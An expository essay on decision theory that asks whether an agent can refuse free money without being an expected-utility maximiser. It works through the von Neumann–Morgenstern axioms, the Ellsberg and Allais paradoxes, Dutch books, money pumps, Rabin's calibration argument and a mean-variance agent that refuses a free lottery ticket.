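# Agents That Turn Down Free Money: Are Any of Them Not Expected-Utility Maximisers?

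## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. Defenders of the theory often argue that an agent that chooses by some other rule will either lose money for certain in some series of bets or pass up money it could have had for certain. The refused gain gets less attention than the certain loss. It raises the question of whether we can name an agent that turns down free money and is not an expected-utility maximiser, which sounds easy to do.

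*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a version of this request that one writer proposed as homework. The student takes an agent whose choices supposedly fit no expected utility function and works out how to pump money from it or how to "present it with money that it would pass up".

A discussion on the forum LessWrong shows how people end up at the second option. In *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, the poster described a rule for an agent that dislikes betting on unknown chances, and claimed that no series of offers could drain its money. A commenter tried to build a set of bets on which the agent would lose whatever happened. The poster replied with the prices at which the agent would buy and sell each bet, the buying prices sometimes well below the selling prices, and the sure loss disappeared. The commenter accepted this but objected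 that the agent was now open to a "type 2" Dutch book, because it would refuse three bets offered one at a time although together they were sure to pay. Someone else in the thread suggested that the agent behaves like a buyer who never pays as much as an expected-utility agent would, combined with a seller who always asks for more. This makes the agent hard to exploit, but it misses deals at prices between the two.

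### Expected utility in one calculation

Suppose an agent's utility for money is the square root of the number of dollars. A ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A sure $36 has a utility of 6, so the agent prefers it to the ticket, even though the ticket pays $50 on average. The agent would sell the ticket for anything above $25. It is therefore ordinary for an expected-utility agent to decline a gamble with a good average when, as here, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

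Doubling all the utilities, or adding seven to each, would not change any choice. Squaring them would, because utility would then equal dollars and the ticket, at 50, would beat the sure $36. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post that attacks the theory, warns that economists also use the word "utility" for a ranking of sure outcomes. Squaring would preserve that ranking, but unlike the utilities used here, it contains no information about gambles.

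### The axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, without assuming any utilities. They proved that the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

Completeness and transitivity together give an ordering of lotteries. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Completeness is more demanding than it looks, because an agent can pick something without having a preference. *There are no coherence theorems* describes someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent,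 adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a gap in their preferences, and completeness fails.

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, settles the choice. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefer Y to some other gamble between X and Z. Someone who would refuse a million dollars if it came with any risk at all of a broken arm violates this axiom.

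Independence concerns mixtures. If the agent prefers X to Y, then for every lottery Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1 it also prefers

pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.

Under the independence axiom, mixing the same thing into both options, at the same chance, never changes which one the agent prefers. This axiom makes the value of a lottery a plain weighted sum, and most of the rival theories drop or weaken it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists one further condition, that an agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery with the same final chances.

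All of this takes the probabilities as given, as with dice. Leonard Savage covered cases where they are not given by deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences among actions. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same result in some event, the agent's choice between them should not depend on what that shared result is.

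None of these axioms mentions losing money or leaving it behind. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results that people usually cite and finds none which shows, without further assumptions, that departing from expected utility exposes an agent to dominated choices. The essay calls a choice dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. A critic in the comments thought it unfair to blame people for leaving premises out of an informal summary, but agreed about what the theorems prove. We therefore need a separate argument that agents who violate an axiom will lose out. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the usual one, which is that violators will make patently bad choices in certain multi-stage decision problems.

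### Two patterns of choice that break the axioms

The first pattern comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in unknown proportion. (The original version used red, black and yellow balls, with $100 at stake, according to the economics site EconPort.) Someone draws a ball, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
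| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Green | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or blue | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Green or blue | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on green, but would also rather bet on green-or-blue than on red-or-blue. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first requires red to be more likely than green, while the second requires green to be more likely than red, since blue adds the same probability to both sides. Changing the utility function does not help, because every bet has the same two prizes. The choices violate the sure-thing principle because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is blue, yet changing that shared payment from $0 to $100 reverses the preference.

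The poster in the LessWrong thread added a 31st red ball to address the suspicion that people are only breaking a tie. An expected-utility agent that regards green and blue as equally likely would then strictly prefer red-or-blue, which has a 61/91 chance of winning, to green-or-blue, which has a 60/91 chance. The poster would still take green-or-blue.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described such choices as deliberate and orderly, and held that a simple decision rule could describe them. Under the thread's rule, for example, the agent has two probability functions instead of one and judges each bet by the worse of its two values. Red has probability 1/3 under both functions. Green has 4/9 and blue 2/9 under one, and the reverse under the other. Red scores 1/3 and green 2/9, so the agent takes red. Green-or-blue scores 2/3 and red-or-blue 5/9, so it takes green-or-blue.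 This preference for known chances, beyond what any one probability function allows, is called ambiguity aversion.

In the second pattern, from the French economist Maurice Allais, all the chances are known. There are 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win, and the prizes are in millions of euros.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
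| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Most people choose A over B, and D over C. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Choosing A over B means that u(1) is greater than 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

The same kind of subtraction shows that choosing D over C implies the reverse inequality, so no utility function over amounts of money produces both choices. Together, the choices violate the independence axiom, because the two pairs of gambles differ only in the prize that both gambles in a pair share on tickets 12 to 100.

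An agent can show one pattern without the other. The poster in the LessWrong thread accepts expected utility whenever all the probabilities are known, so they avoid the Allais pattern but still show the Ellsberg pattern.

Several families of decision rules depart from expected utility. Some replace the single probability function with a set of them. Under the maxmin rule, for instance, an agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Probability-weighting theories, such as John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, keep the known probabilities but let an outcome count for more or less than its probability, depending on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. Mean-variance rules score a gamble by its average payoff minus a penalty for the spread of payoffs. Elliott Thornley, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, recalled that Quiggin's theory was meant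 to describe how people choose rather than how they should, though the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a version of it as rational.

### Sure losses, refused gains and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent might think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, the agent pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. The agent loses because its degrees of belief in rain and no rain add up to more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general version, and notes that if the agent's prices are too low instead, the bookmaker reverses the bets.

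The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that reversing the trades guarantees the agent a gain. If 60 cents is a fair price for each ticket, the agent should be as willing to sell at that price as to buy. If it sells both tickets, it collects $1.20, pays out $1, and gains 20 cents whatever happens. Every Dutch book of this kind can be reversed in this way, and the agent accepts the winning set of bets as readily as the losing one. So incoherent prices alone do not make an agent refuse free money, but a gap between its buying and selling prices can. The gap stops the agent from accepting the losing set and may also stop it from accepting a winning one, which was the complaint about "type 2" Dutch books.

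A money pump exploits an agent's preferences and doesn't require uncertainty. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They start with a mushroom pizza and pay a cent for each swap to one they like better. They swap to pineapple, then to onions, then back to mushrooms, so they end up with the pizza they started with and have paid three cents.

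What counts as a pump is somewhat disputed. *On The Independence Axiom* originally treated an agent as safe if it foresees its own later choices and plans around them, since nobody can then lure it away from its plan. Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, an agent is pumped if it knows in advance what decisions it will face and still ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. An agent that foresees its own choices can still do that by choosing a dominated plan at the outset. The post's author added a note conceding the point.

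An agent that refuses a sure gain, by contrast, need not lose any money. It is only worse off than it would have been had it accepted, and that comparison is easy to get wrong. One commenter in the LessWrong thread imagined two agents, one holding a bet with a known even chance of winning and the other a bet whose chance is a half, give or take a quarter. A government agency offers each of them a tenth of the prize to swap. Two expected-utility agents who put both chances at one half would swap and collect the subsidy, while two ambiguity-averse agents would not. The poster replied that one could "prove" in the same way that a rock is worth at least $90, by offering $10 each to its owner and to someone with $100 if they will trade. This is a good answer, because an agent that refuses the swap is not refusing a sure gain, even though the subsidy is certain. Whoever gives up the known bet may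 find that it would have won and that the new one has lost, and a tenth of the prize does not cover the difference.

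## How to recognise free money, and how to recognise an expected-utility agent

To tell whether an offer is free money, we have to list the possible states of the world and compare how the agent ends up in each if it accepts and if it refuses. The subsidy for swapping bets looked like free money because the payment was certain, but the payment is only part of the agent's final outcome.

Suppose an agent has $10 however a die lands if it refuses an offer. Here are some offers it might get, with the amount it would have if it accepted.

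| Choice | Die shows 1 to 5 | Die shows 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $10 | $10 |
| A dollar more | $11 | $11 |
| Bonus on a six | $10 | $15 |
| Long shot | $0 | $90 |

An offer is free money only if it leaves the agent better off in every state, as an extra dollar for certain does. A bonus paid only when a die lands on six doesn't qualify, although accepting it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. Swapping a sure $10 for a gamble that pays $90 on a six is better on average, at $15, but leaves the agent with nothing five times out of six. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility turns the gamble down, because its expected utility is about 1.6, compared with about 3.2 for keeping the $10.

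The bonus on a six doesn't count as free money here, though it's hard to see why anyone would refuse it, because an expected-utility agent may do so. If the agent is certain that the die will not land on six, it gets the same expected utility with or without the bonus. *Lexicographic probabilities and choice under uncertainty*, a paper in economic theory, traces this to how the standard theory treats events with probability zero: conditional on such an event, the agent is indifferent between all its options. Requiring agents to give every state a positive probability would ensure that they always take the bonus. The paper rejects this requirement as too restrictive, partly because game theorists want to describe players who are certain of what the others will do. It offers a different theory, in which the agent has a ranked list of probability functions and uses the later ones to break ties.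 Since refusing the bonus may only show, under the standard theory, that the agent is certain the die won't land on six, "dominated" will mean worse in every state from here on. This is stricter than the definition in *There are no coherence theorems*.

The states also need to be detailed enough to determine what each option pays. Suppose an agent has a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and someone offers to swap it for one that pays $100 unless a die lands on six. The swap raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 5/6, so any expected-utility agent that accepts those chances and likes money will make it. Refusing would be strange, but it wouldn't be turning down free money, because the agent does better with its old ticket if the coin lands heads and the die lands on six.

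The table should also include small costs. In the comments on *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a LessWrong post, someone considers a coin flip that wins 55 cents or loses 50. The bet is worth 2.5 cents on average, but the commenter would refuse it because thinking about it, looking for a catch and collecting the winnings would cost more than that. An agent could turn down a sure gain of one cent for the same reason.

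### Why no expected-utility agent refuses free money

Write x(s) for the money the agent ends up with in state s if it accepts, and y(s) for the money it ends up with if it refuses. Free money means that x(s) is greater than y(s) in every state. Let u be a utility function that rises with money, and let P(s) be the agent's probability for state s. Then:

u(x(s)) > u(y(s)) for every s, because u rises with money;

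Σ P(s)u(x(s)) > Σ P(s)u(y(s)), because the probabilities are never negative and add up to one.

So accepting has the higher expected utility. The proof works for any probabilities and any utility curve, whether risk-averse or risk-seeking, as long as more money always means more utility.

It does assume that the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. Suppose your aunt will leave you either $1,000 or nothing, and she also offers you $5 today. Taking the $5 leaves you $5 richer in either case. But if she leaves money only to relatives who refuse gifts, you get $1,000 by refusing and $5 by accepting, so you should refuse. The inheritance depends on your choice, so it shouldn't be treated as a state. If the states are instead the rules your aunt might follow, accepting costs you $995 in one of them, so the $5 isn't free.

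It also assumes that the agent wants money. Someone who has taken a vow of poverty and wants to own as little as possible can refuse $5 and still maximise expected utility. So before we accept a refusal as an example, we should check that the agent takes money in other situations.

### Refusals that some belief would justify

To show that a refusal could have come from an expected-utility agent, one can start with the mildest adjustment, which is to the agent's beliefs. If that fails, one can also make its utility nonlinear in money, and if that fails too, one can change what counts as an outcome. The more adjustments the refusal needs, the less we learn from making it fit, because more kinds of behaviour would also have fitted.

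When a single yes-or-no offer isn't free money, beliefs alone can explain why an expected-utility agent refuses it. Such an offer leaves the agent no better off in at least one state. An agent certain of that state gains nothing by accepting, so it may refuse, whatever its utility function. The belief may be silly, but the theory allows silly beliefs.

A similar result holds with more than two options, but it is harder to prove. The statistician Abraham Wald found the original version. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that, under weak conditions, if a statistical procedure is not best under any prior probabilities, then another procedure is best under some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth is. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, dealt with the case of finitely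 many possible truths and decisions. The game theorist David Pearce proved the version that economists now use in 1984, though Battigalli (2026), in the lecture slides *Justifiability and Dominance*, points out that Pearce was rediscovering an earlier result.

Pearce's lemma covers problems with finitely many options and states. It holds that an option is best under some belief if and only if no other option, and no random mixture of options, has a higher expected utility in every state. Battigalli's example (with the options relabelled) shows that the mixtures matter. The numbers are utilities.

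| Option | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| d | 4 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 |

Option e is worse than c in both states, so no belief justifies choosing it. Option d is never better than a, but an agent that is certain of left has no reason to prefer a, so it may still choose d.

No single option beats option c in both states, but tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b does, because the toss has an expected utility of 2.5 in both states. There is also no belief that makes c the best option. If left is at least as likely as right, a has an expected utility of at least 2.5, and if right is at least as likely as left, b does.

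To see why this always works, imagine a game about whether the agent should switch away from some option. The first player proposes a switch, possibly to a mixture, to maximise the agent's gain. The second player picks the agent's belief to minimise that gain. If nothing dominates the option, then for every proposed switch the second player can find a state in which the switch gains nothing. John von Neumann's maxmin theorem shows that neither player does worse by moving first, provided both may choose mixtures. The second player can therefore pick one belief in advance under which no switch gains anything, so the agent's option is best under that belief. For c, the first player can secure a gain of 0.5 whoever moves first.

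A single choice like c can show that an agent isn't maximising expected utility. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, give an example with two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 49 white balls and 51 black, and the other holds white and black balls in unknown proportion. The agent can bet on black from the unknown urn, white from the unknown urn, or white from the known urn, all for the same prize. If it bets on the known urn, it has a 49% chance of winning. But under any belief about the unknown urn, either black or white has at least a 50% chance there, so no belief justifies the choice. As with Ellsberg's bets, changing the agent's utilities can't justify it either.

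Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that the agent could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, which would give it a 50% chance of winning no matter what the urn contains. An agent that doesn't do this passes up a better chance of winning, but it hasn't refused free money, because it could draw a white ball from the known urn when the coin toss would have led it to bet on the wrong colour.

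### Suspicion as a belief

Agents usually refuse generous offers because they don't believe them. Suppose a stranger offers an agent $5, and the agent assigns probability p to a catch that would cost it $100 later. If its utility is the number of dollars it has, accepting changes its expected utility by 5 − 100p, so it declines when p is above 5%. The table of states now has a column in which accepting leaves the agent $95 worse off. The stranger may know there is no catch, but the calculation uses the agent's probabilities.

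An agent needs far less suspicion than this to turn down a bet. If a coin flip wins $55 or loses $50, the agent breaks even when its chance of winning is 50/105, or about 47.6%. It therefore only has to suspect that the coin is slightly biased against it to decline.

In the comments on *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, one commenter complains that experimenters assume subjects should believe the stated odds. Someone who has come across three-card monte and extended warranties might reasonably doubt them. Another commenter would turn down a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, because whoever offers it probably knows something about the coin, but would happily take the same bet if the result came from a random number service that was very hard to rig.

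We can therefore check for this suspicion. If the agent refuses because it doubts the coin, a trustworthy coin should change its answer. We can also vary the offer. If the agent has a fixed 6% suspicion of a $100 catch, it declines $5 but should accept $10. If it declines $10 too, its suspicion must have grown with the offer. That larger suspicion is still a belief, and perhaps a sensible one. Experimenters have found that people sometimes become more suspicious of larger offers.

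To rule out suspicion, we have to stipulate full disclosure, meaning that the agent knows every offer it will get and knows that there is no catch. The column with the loss then disappears, and the two-line proof applies. Without that stipulation, an agent that refuses money is usually just wary.

### Reckless and cautious utility

Pearce's lemma takes the utilities as fixed, but an observer rarely knows them. Suppose the numbers in Battigalli's table are dollars and we can choose the utility function. If left and right are equally likely, a and b each give an even chance of $4 or $1, while c gives a sure $2.

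| Utility of m dollars | c | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| m² | 4 | 8.5 |
| m | 2 | 2.5 |
| √m | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| log m | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1/m | −0.5 | −0.625 |

An agent with square-root utility is not cautious enough to choose c. With logarithmic utility the options tie, and with utility −1/m, which makes the agent even more cautious, c is the best choice. So choosing c looked impossible for an expected-utility agent only because we had fixed the agent's attitude to risk.

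This is an instance of a more general result. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, keeps the players' rankings of sure outcomes in a game fixed and varies their attitudes to risk. As players become more cautious, the set of choices that some reasonable belief could justify always grows. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) describes the limit of this growth in games without ties. If players are cautious enough, the only choices that remain unjustifiable are those removed by a process that eliminates an option only when another single option, rather than a mixture, dominates it. This holds because, if no single option dominates yours, each rival option does worse than yours in some state, and a sufficiently cautious agent can care more about that shortfall than about everything the rival would gain elsewhere. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing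 Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, proves a related theorem for games played over time, again letting the observer choose both the utilities and the beliefs.

Strange attitudes to risk can thus explain many choices, but never a dominated one. Suppose a reckless agent, whose utility is the square of its money, can have either $40 for certain or a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $500. The $40 has a utility of 40² = 1,600, and the ticket has an expected utility of 0.01 × 500² = 2,500. So the agent gives up $40 for a ticket that pays $5 on average.

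The $40 the agent turned down was not free, because taking it meant giving up the ticket, which might have won. The agent refused because it values large sums far more than small ones. If we offer it both the $40 and the ticket, it takes both, for an expected utility of 0.01 × 540² + 0.99 × 40² = 4,500. Most people would still call the refusal throwing money away, and over many such choices the agent will very probably end up poorer than its neighbours.

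The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected-utility agent's utility depends on its total wealth, a little caution about small bets soon leads to absurd caution about large ones. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* gives the example of Neville, who would turn down an even chance of gaining $55 or losing $50 at any level of wealth up to $20,000.

Neville's refusal means that gaining $55 would add no more utility than losing $50 would take away. Each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before it. Therefore, an extra dollar at the top of the bet's range is worth at most 50/55, or 10/11, of an extra dollar at the bottom. The top and bottom are $105 apart, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh every time Neville's wealth rises by $105.

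This compounds very fast. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to Neville when he has $15,000. The next $5,040 then add at most 1,143 units in total, and each dollar after that adds less than 0.012. Each dollar is worth more as his wealth falls, so losing $1,500 lowers his utility by at least 2,937 units. Neville must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or gaining $150,000.

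Even this is not a refusal of free money, because he would lose $1,500 half the time. Some real people appear to be about as cautious. A commenter recalled a survey in which a fair number of people preferred a sure $500 to a 15% chance of $1 million, and another commenter traced the survey to a 2005 article by Shane Frederick. The post's author replied that diminishing utility doesn't explain most people's betting, because many would refuse the small bet and accept the large one. No utility function of total wealth in which each dollar is worth less than the last is consistent with both choices.

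One reader objected that Neville would stop refusing the bet if someone described it to him as ending up with either $14,950 or $15,055. I think this is a fair point about how people ought to choose, but it doesn't make expected utility an accurate description of how they do choose. Giving up expected utility doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general non-expected-utility theories.

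### Patterns across several choices

Neville's answers conflict with expected-utility maximisation only in combination. The same is true of the Ellsberg and Allais patterns, where some expected-utility agent could make either choice, but none could make both. An example built from undominated refusals therefore needs at least two refusals, and must show that no single expected-utility agent would make all of them.

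Greinecker and Kuzmics describe a simple case of this, in which an agent can buy or sell up to one unit of an asset at the market price. The asset will be worth either $1 or −$1. Suppose the agent follows the maxmin rule and its probabilities for the $1 outcome range from 1/4 to 3/4, so the asset's expected value ranges from −$0.50 to $0.50. At a price of $0.20, buying one unit has a worst expected result of −$0.70 and selling one has a worst expected result of −$0.30, so the agent does nothing. It also does nothing at −$0.20, or at any other price between −$0.50 and $0.50.

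An expected-utility agent that values money in proportion to its amount can stay out of the market at $0.20 only if it gives the good result a probability of exactly 60%. To stay out at −$0.20, it would need a probability of exactly 40%, so it can't stay out at both prices. A more cautious agent with a smooth utility curve would still trade a small amount at every price except one. An agent whose curve bends sharply at its current wealth could stay out at both prices, but the bend would have to move whenever the agent became richer or poorer, so the agent would no longer have a single utility function.

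The pattern disappears if the agent has to decide about all the prices together. Suppose the price will be $0.20 or −$0.20 with equal chances, and the agent must leave instructions before it finds out which. It could choose never to trade, or to buy at −$0.20 and sell at $0.20. If the asset is worth $1, the purchase gains $1.20 and the sale loses $0.80, for an average gain of $0.20. If the asset is worth −$1, the purchase loses $0.80 and the sale gains $1.20, so the average gain is still $0.20. The maxmin agent therefore prefers trading on these instructions to never trading, and so does an expected-utility agent that thinks both values equally likely.

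Greinecker and Kuzmics prove, for a wide range of theories of ambiguity aversion, that an ambiguity-averse trader who can place limit orders chooses only orders that an expected-utility trader with the same utility function might also choose. Limit orders are instructions, set in advance, that depend on the price. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, had drawn a similar conclusion about people who follow Wald's approach to statistical decisions. Their preferences may conflict with expected utility, but they always choose as if they were maximising it.

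So anyone who proposes an example must specify which choices the agent makes separately. That separation also affects the grade of the gain. The $0.20 in the trading example is an average over the two prices, and an agent that buys at −$0.20 can still lose $0.80, so refusing to trade there is not enough to count as refusing free money.

### What counts as an outcome

No belief or utility curve can explain a dominated choice by an agent that wants more money. The only remaining defence is that the agent also cares about something besides money.

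An agent might dislike gifts because they make it feel indebted. If that feeling is as bad as losing $8, accepting a $5 gift is worth 5 − 8 = −3, so the agent maximises expected utility by refusing. If this explanation is right, the agent should accept a $10 gift, and it should accept $5 as wages or pick it up off the pavement. If it refuses gifts of every size, we have to attribute to it a dislike that no sum of money outweighs, which is much stranger.

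But we could also explain the refusal without any such risk, by assigning a utility of one to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. One commenter on *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* argues that utility-based models fit any computable agent, and considers this a useful common framework for comparing goals. Others reply that to write down such a utility function you must already know what the agent would do in every possible situation, so you learn nothing new from it.

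*On The Independence Axiom* accuses defenders of expected utility of switching between two versions of the independence axiom as it suits them. In the first, any feeling or piece of context can be added to an outcome. No pattern of choice can then violate the axiom, so it is unfalsifiable and can't show that anyone's choices are irrational. In the second, outcomes are the things that economists and financial advisers usually measure, such as money or years of life. This version does have content, and the Allais pattern violates it.

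Thornley defends re-describing the outcomes in the Allais case. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a sure million may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from a gamble that would probably have paid nothing. If so, these are different outcomes, and a person who prefers A to B and D to C hasn't violated independence. It would be odd to insist that disappointment can't matter to anyone because it makes the theory harder to test.

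Another commenter suggested testing Thornley's explanation by giving the prize to a charity and never telling the person choosing what happened. That person would have no disappointment to avoid, so if people still showed the Allais pattern, the explanation would fail for them. Neither of them knew of a study that had tried this. One reader said they would still choose A and D, but that it would depend on how well funded the charity was, which suggests that their answer partly reflected how much good the money would do. Someone else tried smaller sums, with a friend receiving $10 or $50, and chose B and D, which is consistent with independence.

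Benja Fallenstein discusses the general problem in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post from 2012. She imagines a manager, Alice, who gives an employee a larger bonus because she could have recommended him for a better project and didn't. Fallenstein argues that decision theory still constrains Alice even if that history counts as part of the outcome, because Alice may care about anything she likes but there are many things she does not care about. An outcome should contain everything that matters to her and nothing else. She must then be indifferent between two actions if both are sure to produce the same outcome, or if each outcome is as likely under one action as under the other.

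Fallenstein applies this to a parent with one old car and two children. The parent has no preference about which child gets the car but would rather toss a coin than simply pick one, which looks like a violation of independence. Perhaps the parent values giving each child an even chance. But suppose the parent could instead ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved, and thinks either answer equally likely. Asking the teacher would give each child the same chance as the coin, so a parent who still prefers the coin must care about something besides the chances, and has to say what it is. Re-describing the outcome therefore commits the parent to further preferences.

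The philosopher John Broome places a different limit on re-description. On his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Disappointment may well pass this test, but the bare fact that the agent could have chosen something else probably doesn't. This limit gives the axioms some content again, but we can't apply them without first judging which preferences are reasonable. For the agent that refuses gifts, we would have to decide whether a dislike of being indebted is a good enough reason to treat a $5 gift and a $5 wage as different outcomes, and we couldn't decide that from its choices alone.

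## A single offer that cannot lose

Suppose an agent gets a single offer, knows its full terms, and will get no further offers. If it accepts, it receives a free ticket that pays $1,001 with 1% probability and $1 otherwise. If it refuses, nothing changes. The ticket is free money because it leaves the agent at least $1 richer whatever happens. Any expected-utility agent that likes money therefore accepts it, but an agent that follows one of the best-known rules in finance refuses it.

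### The mean-variance agent

In the 1950s Harry Markowitz proposed comparing investments by two numbers, the mean of the return and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, describe this as the most widely recognised framework for decisions in business. To choose between options, an agent also needs a rate at which to trade one number against the other. Suppose it scores each option at its mean in dollars minus 0.01 times its variance. For the ticket:

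mean = 0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1 = 11

variance = 0.01 × 990² + 0.99 × 10² = 9,900

score = 11 − 0.01 × 9,900 = −88

Refusing has a mean and variance of zero, so it scores zero, which is more than the ticket scores, and the agent refuses. A sure extra $10,000 wouldn't change its choice, because it would add 10,000 to both scores. If the agent had inherited the ticket, it would accept a sure loss, paying up to $88 for someone to take it away.

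The agent has nothing against the sure dollar. It objects to the size of the bonus that comes with it.

| Bonus (1% chance) on top of a sure $1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $50 | 1.50 | 24.75 | 1.25 |
| $100 | 2 | 99 | 1.01 |
| $200 | 3 | 396 | −0.96 |
| $1,000 | 11 | 9,900 | −88 |

The mean grows in proportion to the bonus, but the variance grows with the square of the bonus, so a large enough bonus always lowers the score. With this penalty, an extra dollar in some state raises the score only while the payoff there is less than $50 above the mean. A smaller penalty raises that limit but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of 0.0001 times the variance, the agent accepts the ticket when the bonus is $1,000 but refuses it when the bonus is $11,000.

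The ticket and its arithmetic are new here, but the insurance theorist Karl Borch criticised the mean-variance rule for the same weakness in *A Note on Uncertainty and Indifference Curves* (1969). Johnstone and Lindley illustrate his criticism with two tickets. With even chances, the first pays $25 or loses $5, and the second pays $45 or loses $5. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are 225 and 625. The second ticket is obviously better, but an agent with a penalty of 0.025 gives both a score of 4.375, and an agent with any heavier penalty prefers the first.

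Borch had a general recipe for such pairs. Take two combinations of mean and standard deviation (the square root of the variance), say μ₁, σ₁ and μ₂, σ₂, between which the agent is indifferent. Then build two tickets that share a losing payoff x and a chance p of winning:

x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁) / (σ₁ − σ₂)

p = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

In the example, x is −5 and p is 1/2. The two tickets always need different winning payoffs to produce the required means and standard deviations, so one ticket is plainly better, but the agent is indifferent between them.

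Borch concluded that nobody could sensibly be indifferent between two different combinations of mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley think his argument shows only that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between every pair of investments with those means and variances.

If every payoff on offer followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, our mean-variance agent would choose exactly like an expected-utility agent whose utility for m dollars is −e^(−0.02m). An observer who saw only those choices could never tell the two apart, so an example has to include something as lopsided as the free ticket. The expected-utility agent values the ticket at about $1.50 and takes it, which our agent does not.

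### Trying to reduce the refusal

The obvious candidate for an expected-utility agent that makes the same choice is one with quadratic utility, because the expected square of a payoff depends only on its mean and variance. Let the utility of m dollars be m − 0.01m². The expected utility of the ticket is then

mean − 0.01 × (variance + mean²) = 11 − 0.01 × (9,900 + 121) = −89.21.

Refusing has a utility of zero, so this agent refuses too. But its utility peaks at $50 and is negative above $100, so it would also refuse a sure $1,001, which has a utility of about −9,019. The mean-variance agent takes a sure $1,001 because that payment has no variance.

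No other utility function does better. The mean-variance agent takes a sure $1 over nothing and a sure $1,001 over nothing, but refuses a ticket certain to pay one or the other. An expected-utility agent that made the first two choices would have u(1) > u(0) and u(1,001) > u(0). Whatever probability q it gave to the large prize, it would then have

q × u(1,001) + (1 − q) × u(1) > u(0),

and it would take the ticket. This argument allows for any belief about the ticket's chances and any attitude to risk. It doesn't even require utility to rise with money everywhere, because the two extra choices establish that the agent wants these particular sums.

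Two changes also show where the agent breaks the independence axiom. The first replaces a certainty of nothing with a 99% chance of $1, which raises the score from 0 to about 0.99. The second replaces the remaining 1% chance of nothing with a 1% chance of $1,001. The agent prefers $1,001 to nothing, so by independence this should also raise the score, but the score falls to −88.

That leaves re-description of outcomes. Variance is an average of squared distances, so we can rewrite the agent's score as an expected value in which each payoff x counts for

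x − 0.01 × (x − mean)².

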